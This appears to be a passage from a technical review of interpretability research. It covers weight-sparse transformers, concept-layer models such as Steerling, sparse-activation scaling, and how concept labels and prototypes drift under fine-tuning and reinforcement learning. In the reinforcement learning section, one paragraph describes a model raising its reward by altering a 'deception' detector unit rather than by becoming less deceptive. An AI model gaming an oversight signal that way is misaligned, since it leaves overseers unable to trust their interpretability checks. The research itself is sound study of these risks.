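The maximum length of Steerling's explanations stays the same as the model grows, because the design limits each word's score to 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts, even if the library grew to millions. But these explanations cover only the last step of the computation. Gao and colleagues try to trace a behaviour through every layer of a weight-sparse model, so the length of their explanation depends on how complicated the behaviour is.

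On a fixed set of simple tasks, wider models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits. However, people build larger models to do harder tasks, and in the three circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand, the number of connections grows quickly as the tasks get harder. The table counts every connection between a circuit's main parts and the rest of the network, including those the circuit doesn't use.

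| Task | Connections |
|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 |
| Counting brackets, main parts only | 283 |
| Counting brackets, including parts left out of the description | 1,500 |

The descriptions stay short. The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 connections, and the simplified bracket counter uses only 4. But a person has to examine and rule out a growing number of connections to find the few that matter. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but they doubt it for the other two, even though these are small models choosing between two possible tokens.

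Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as difficult in November 2026. Part of the difficulty is the compute required, because ordinary hardware also processes the weights that are zero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 50 million nonzero weights needs matrices with 50 billion entries.

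Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. More compute may not remove this limit, however much is used. They still hope to build a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3. If the same small patterns recur in circuits of all sizes, researchers would learn from these models what to look for in larger dense ones.

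Sparse activations may be cheaper to scale. In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported on 35 five-layer models trained on children's stories, with different widths and different numbers of active units. The loss roughly followed

$$L = 1.70\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015},$$

where M is the number of feedforward units divided by the width of the layer's input, and K is the number of units active on each token. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase.

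The version Korznikov and colleagues studied most closely, with M = 32 and K = 8, was much more legible than a dense model with the same loss. A language model described each of 100 units from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the unit would be active on new passages. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one; chance accuracy was 50%. They also looked for the circuits behind 15 of the sparse model's predictions. In 14 cases, 50 units or fewer were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12 units.

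In the widest model with K = 8, 23% of the units were almost never active, which wasted much of the added width. The formula comes from models that differ only in the width and sparsity of their feedforward layers. It doesn't show whether the same exchange would work in a large model trained on ordinary text, or whether that model's circuits would stay as short on tasks harder than finishing a sentence in a children's story.

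### Leaving the reading to AI

Gao and colleagues expect that explaining complex behaviour in larger sparse models may require using AI to interpret the circuits. They suspect that a lack of simple parts to describe has held back automated explanation, and that sparse circuits could supply those parts.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's work gives this hope some support. Their automated method left most nonzero weights in two sparse models unexplained, but it did better on the weights that matter most, reliably explaining roughly a quarter of those whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

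Applying the method to a much larger model would take a lot of computation. At 100 candidate functions per weight, a model with 50 million nonzero weights would need 5 billion functions, and the program would have to test each one by running the model on sample text. Even if every weight had a good explanation, nobody could read 50 million explanations. Another AI system would have to combine them into an account of what the model does, and people would need a way to check that account.

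Steerling's alignment score depends on an AI judge, Mistral. Madsen and colleagues argue that their study with people supports using Mistral, but the participants saw words taken from labelled text, not words promoted by a trained model. They also agreed only moderately about which word lists formed a recognisable concept (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study therefore can't show whether people would notice the improvement that Mistral's ratings suggest from small to large models.

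Alignment also can't detect leakage, and a larger model has more capacity to encode extra information in the activation of a concept such as "football".

People have rarely judged the legibility of units in models of very different sizes. They did in the SoLU experiments, and the advantage over ordinary models was much smaller in the largest model. That could partly be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that legibility gains in small models will survive in large ones.

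## Whether models stay legible after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model before using it, to make it follow instructions or suit their own kind of text. Fine-tuning preserves structural guarantees if the program keeps enforcing them, but it may not preserve learned correspondences, such as the match between a unit and its label.

### An exact sum with a wrong label

In the earlier example, the unit labelled "sports" has a weight of 2 into the score for the word "goal". Suppose a bank fine-tunes the model on financial news, using only the next-word prediction loss. Financial news also mentions goals, such as sales goals, and activating the sports unit on these passages is an easy way to make "goal" more likely.

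| Passage | Activation before | Added to "goal" | Activation after | Added to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Sales report | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The sum is still exact, since setting the unit to zero on the sales report lowers the score by exactly 1.4. But the label is now wrong, so a user would conclude that the model predicted "goal" because the passage was about sports. Anyone who switched the unit off to keep football out of the bank's reports would also affect sentences about sales.

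The original training penalized this with a concept loss, but the bank's fine-tuning has no such term. In the original training, an activation of 0.7 on a passage without the "sports" label would have added −log 0.3, or about 1.2, to that concept's loss.

Something similar happens in ordinary language models. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) removed the units for place names from small models and then trained the models further. Units that had responded to similar concepts began to respond to place names too, while keeping part of their old role. This shows that units can acquire a second meaning, but not how often normal fine-tuning causes it, because removing units puts unusual pressure on a network to reuse the others.

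Freezing the sports unit's weights might not help, because its input comes from layers that still change. *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (2026) tested two safeguards while fine-tuning an ordinary model, using features from a sparse autoencoder. The first steered weight changes away from the directions of features unrelated to the new task, but those features' activations still drifted. The second penalised changes in the activations themselves, which reduced the drift. Protecting every feature this way made the model worse at the new task, so the best results came from protecting only the unrelated ones.

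### Steerling from pretraining to instruction tuning

Madsen and colleagues measured the legibility of Steerling, their language model with a concept layer, after each of its three training stages.

| Measure | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
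| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Label alignment (maximum 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Contribution and alignment rose slightly at each stage. The independence loss worsened during instruction tuning, rising by 85% to above its peak late in pretraining. Madsen and colleagues mistakenly write that it "does decrease", but they correctly interpret the change as more overlap between the named and unlabelled concepts, which makes a named concept harder to switch off completely.

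They aren't sure why this happened. They suggest that concepts may be harder to predict because an answer often involves different concepts from the question before it, whereas neighbouring passages in ordinary text tend to share theirs. They also suggest that alignment might be better because answers are more direct than web text.

The rise in contribution is weak evidence of greater legibility, because the measure also counts unlabelled concepts. Part of the first increase may also come from switching off the residual more often during mid-training, 30% of the time instead of 10%.

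None of the four measures would reliably detect a "sports" unit that had started responding to business. Alignment depends on the words a concept's vector promotes, which could still be "goal" and "match". Concept loss depends on when the unit is active, but a wrong activation of 0.8 adds only 0.00005 to the average over all concepts, too little to show in a figure rounded to 0.002.

During Steerling's instruction tuning, Madsen and colleagues labelled the instruction data with the same automatic system as the pretraining text and kept the concept, reconstruction and independence losses on. The results therefore show what happens when developers continue to train for legibility. A company that fine-tuned Steerling on its own unlabelled documents would have only the word-prediction loss, and the table doesn't show how well the labels would survive that.

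### Concept units trained on new classes

The most direct evidence about labels comes from continual learning, in which a network learns new classes in stages without access to the old training images. In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) trained an image network on the first 40 or 50 classes of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then froze the network and added a label-free concept layer. They introduced the remaining classes in 5, 10 or 20 phases.

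In each phase, GPT-3 proposed concepts for the new classes, and the whole concept layer, including its old units, trained on images of those classes. The researchers tested a term that discourages old units from changing. In simplified form, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i}\text{sim}(q_i, P_i)\;-\;\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old}}\text{sim}(q_i, q_i^{\text{before}}).$$

Here qᵢ lists unit i's outputs on the new images, and Pᵢ lists a vision-language model's scores for the unit's concept on the same images. The second sum rewards old units for keeping the outputs they gave before the phase began. Setting β to zero removes this reward.

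After the last phase, Javadi and colleagues compared each unit's outputs on test images with CLIP's scores for each of the 979 concepts. A unit passed if its own concept was among the five best matches. About 0.5% of units would pass by chance. The accuracy figures are averages over all phases, and all figures are percentages.

| Phases | Units passed, no protection | Units passed, with protection | Accuracy, no protection | Accuracy, with protection |
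|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.3 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| 10 | 41.6 | 74.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| 20 | 23.6 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 66.9 |

With 20 phases and no protection, three quarters of the units did not match their names, yet accuracy was less than a point lower than with protection. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. The final layer trains again in every phase, so it can adjust to whatever the units now encode.

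The units drifted even though their labels remained part of the loss, probably because the new images contain little information about the old concepts. For example, if the three new classes are all kinds of dog, none of them has fins. The loss standardises the scores, so it still pushes the "fins" unit to follow tiny differences between the dogs' CLIP-style scores.

Drift was smaller when the image network was pretrained on a large dataset. On CIFAR-100 with 20 phases, 68.8% of units passed without protection and 71.8% passed with it. Some failures may come from disagreement between CLIP and SigLIP, the model that supplied the training scores, rather than from drift. But this disagreement affects networks with and without protection, so it can't easily explain the large gap between them on ImageNet.

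Preserving accuracy required a separate method. Javadi and colleagues replaced the missing images of an old class with features from a similar new class, shifted so that their average matched the old class's stored average. On CIFAR-100 with 20 phases, these substitutes raised accuracy from 16.9% to 67.6%. Adding the protection for concept units raised it only to 67.8%.

This experiment also differs somewhat from ordinary fine-tuning because it kept the image network frozen and the concept loss on. Without either safeguard, labels could drift further, although a short round of fine-tuning might change them less than the experiment's 20 phases did.

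If the image network stays frozen, a concept layer can avoid this kind of forgetting altogether. Lai (2024), in *Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old*, uses ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}C,$$

where X contains the image features and C the concept labels. Both products are sums over images, so the program can store them and add each new image's share. For a fixed list of concepts, the result is the same as training on all the images at once. But the method needs concept labels for every image, and it no longer works if the features change.

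Another option is to retrain only the part of the model that comes after the concepts. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) does this for medical predictions, where the link between a patient's characteristics and the outcome may change over time. The concept scores for any given patient can't change, because the part that computes them stays fixed.

The labels can still become less accurate if the inputs change. When Koh and colleagues put birds on unfamiliar backgrounds, concept errors doubled without further training. Some systems adapt to such shifts by updating their weights while in use. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) found that explanations of ordinary networks changed most when adaptation affected features throughout the network. Explanations were almost perfectly stable in transformers that adapted only a few normalisation settings and the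 final layer.

Longer training on the same data can also reduce legibility. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) scored how well the concepts found in each layer of a graph network accounted for the answers. In one layer, the score rose for about 1,500 passes through the data and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving. Scores in the other layers stayed stable, and a variant of the network trained more smoothly, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

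It is unclear whether built-in labels drift more or less than features found in ordinary networks. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) compared the nine images that most activated each of several sparse-autoencoder features before and after an ordinary network learned a new task. The images remained very similar, with some contamination. But strong activations are usually the easiest to interpret, and this test can't be compared directly with the one Javadi and colleagues used.

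### Prototypes that no longer match their own images

A prototype can lose its meaning even if its stored vector never changes. Suppose the prototype is (1, 0), the representation of a wing in one training photograph. After the image network learns new species, it might represent the same wing as (0.6, 0.8). The squared distance between the wing and the prototype is now 0.8, and ProtoPNet's similarity score falls from 9.2 to 0.8 (with ε = 0.0001). The program would still display the old photograph, although the prototype no longer represents the wing in it.

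Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, measured the effect by teaching ProtoPNets the 200 bird species in four groups. They recorded which part of an image each prototype matched when the network first learned it, and how much this region overlapped with the one it matched after later groups. Their own method penalises changes in similarity at the patches that best match an old prototype:

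$$\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\big|\,\text{sim}(p^{\text{old}}, z_{ij}) - \text{sim}(p^{\text{new}}, z_{ij})\,\big|.$$

The two similarities come from the network before and after the update, and S is 1 at the best-matching patches and 0 elsewhere. The accuracy figures below come from tests that gave the model each bird's group.

| Method | Overlap (maximum 1) | Accuracy on first group | Accuracy on last group |
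|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| Protecting important weights | 0.334 | 24.4% | 60.2% |
| Protecting similarities | 0.728 | 52.3% | 72.3% |
| Freezing the network | Not reported | 80.6% | 45.5% |

Plain fine-tuning ruined both the old explanations and the old predictions, so in this case the developer would have noticed a problem from the fall in accuracy. Freezing preserved the old prototypes best, but the network then learned new species poorly. Protecting similarities was a good compromise between the two. But the overlap shows only that a prototype still responds to the same place in the image.

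### Sparse models and reinforcement learning

No one seems to have published a test of fine-tuning a weight-sparse transformer with and without its limit on connections, but we can work out part of what would happen without the limit. In a matrix with a million entries, of which 1,000 are nonzero, an ordinary training step would update every entry, so most of the zeros would become nonzero after one step. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, would usually fill in the zeros too.

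If fine-tuning keeps only the 1,000 largest weights after every step, as Gao and colleagues did in the original training, the number of connections stays the same. But training can still replace one connection with another, so a circuit traced before fine-tuning might no longer exist. Freezing the positions of the nonzero weights would prevent such replacements. Their values could still change enough to give a unit a new role, though, and only an experiment can show how often that happens.

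Evidence is also thin for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the right ones. Steerling's training stopped before that stage. In concept-based agents, designers can keep the labels in the loss. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) does so with

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C,$$

where the first term comes from the reward and the second penalises wrong concept predictions. As with Steerling, the labels therefore have continuing support.

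Other experiments show that an agent can depend heavily on its concepts. *Prism* (2026) (not the prototype language model) put a concept bottleneck in an agent that plays Go. The agent won all its games against a standard program, but only 51.8% when it moved at random whenever one concept was active. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents failed to learn to balance a pole when their concept predictions were too inaccurate. These results show how concepts affect an agent's performance, but not whether rewards change what the concepts mean.

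*Capsule Lens* (2026) comes closer to that question by testing a model that apparently had no built-in concepts. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the directions that represented a sample of concepts in one layer had rotated by about 11 to 15 degrees (a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033), so they were mostly preserved. Longer training or rewards that depend on the concepts themselves could change them more.

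Madsen and colleagues propose rewards of that kind to influence which concepts a model uses to reach a decision. But if the reward falls whenever a "deception" unit is active, the model can increase its reward either by being less deceptive or by changing the unit so that it no longer detects deception. The reward alone would not discourage the second solution, but adding a concept loss on reliably labelled examples would.

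### Adding structure to a finished model

A developer can add structure at the end instead of protecting labels through every stage. The easiest way is to freeze a finished network and attach a concept layer, as Javadi and colleagues did. This can't change what the network has learned, because its weights stay the same. It only gives people a new way to read and edit information already there.

Further training can go deeper. Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in GPT-2 and in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave each pair of tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to open as few as possible while keeping its loss near a target τ:

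$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\theta}\Big[\text{expected open gates} + \lambda\,(\text{loss}-\tau)\Big].$$

λ falls when the loss is below the target, which shifts training toward closing gates, and rises when the loss is above it, which shifts training back toward predicting words. OLMo ended with 0.44% of its gates open, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In the tasks that Draye and colleagues studied, the sparse models' circuits had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

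The OLMo result is encouraging because LoRA was enough to change a fairly large model. But the method doesn't make the feedforward units sparse or name any part of the model. The sparsity may also be fragile. The model computes its gates from the current tokens, so fine-tuning without the penalty could reopen them.

In the prototype language model PRISM, prototypes matched their nearest tokens much less closely when Ley and colleagues added them to a finished dense model than when they trained the model with them from the start. This suggests that a network adapts better to structure that is present while its representations form, although more training might have narrowed the gap.

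However, adding structure late has a practical advantage. A concept layer fitted after the last round of training describes the model people will use, and a developer can refit it after every update. Labels from pretraining have to remain accurate through all later training.
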